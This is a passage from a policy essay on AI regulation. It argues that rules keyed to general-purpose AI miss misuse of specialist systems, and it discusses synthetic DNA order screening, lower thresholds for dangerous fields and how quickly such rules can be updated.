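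However, some rules on use can act before harm occurs. Section 4.4(b) of the Federal Register text directed officials to set up a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and to make buying from participating suppliers a condition of federal research funding. Such screening applies whether a person or a program designed the sequence. Hacking has no similar step to screen, because the program's output can already be used as a weapon.

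The main risk that rules based on generality fail to cover is therefore the misuse of specialists. But extending these rules to every specialist would burden weather forecasters and chess programmers for almost no benefit. It would be better to add lower thresholds or mandatory tests for a few dangerous fields, as the executive order did for biology, whether or not the system is general.

Someone would have to keep the list of fields up to date, and a new specialist can be trained much faster than a law can be passed. AlphaZero learned shogi in twelve hours, while the AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal to law. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the order's technical thresholds regularly, so they could change without a new law.
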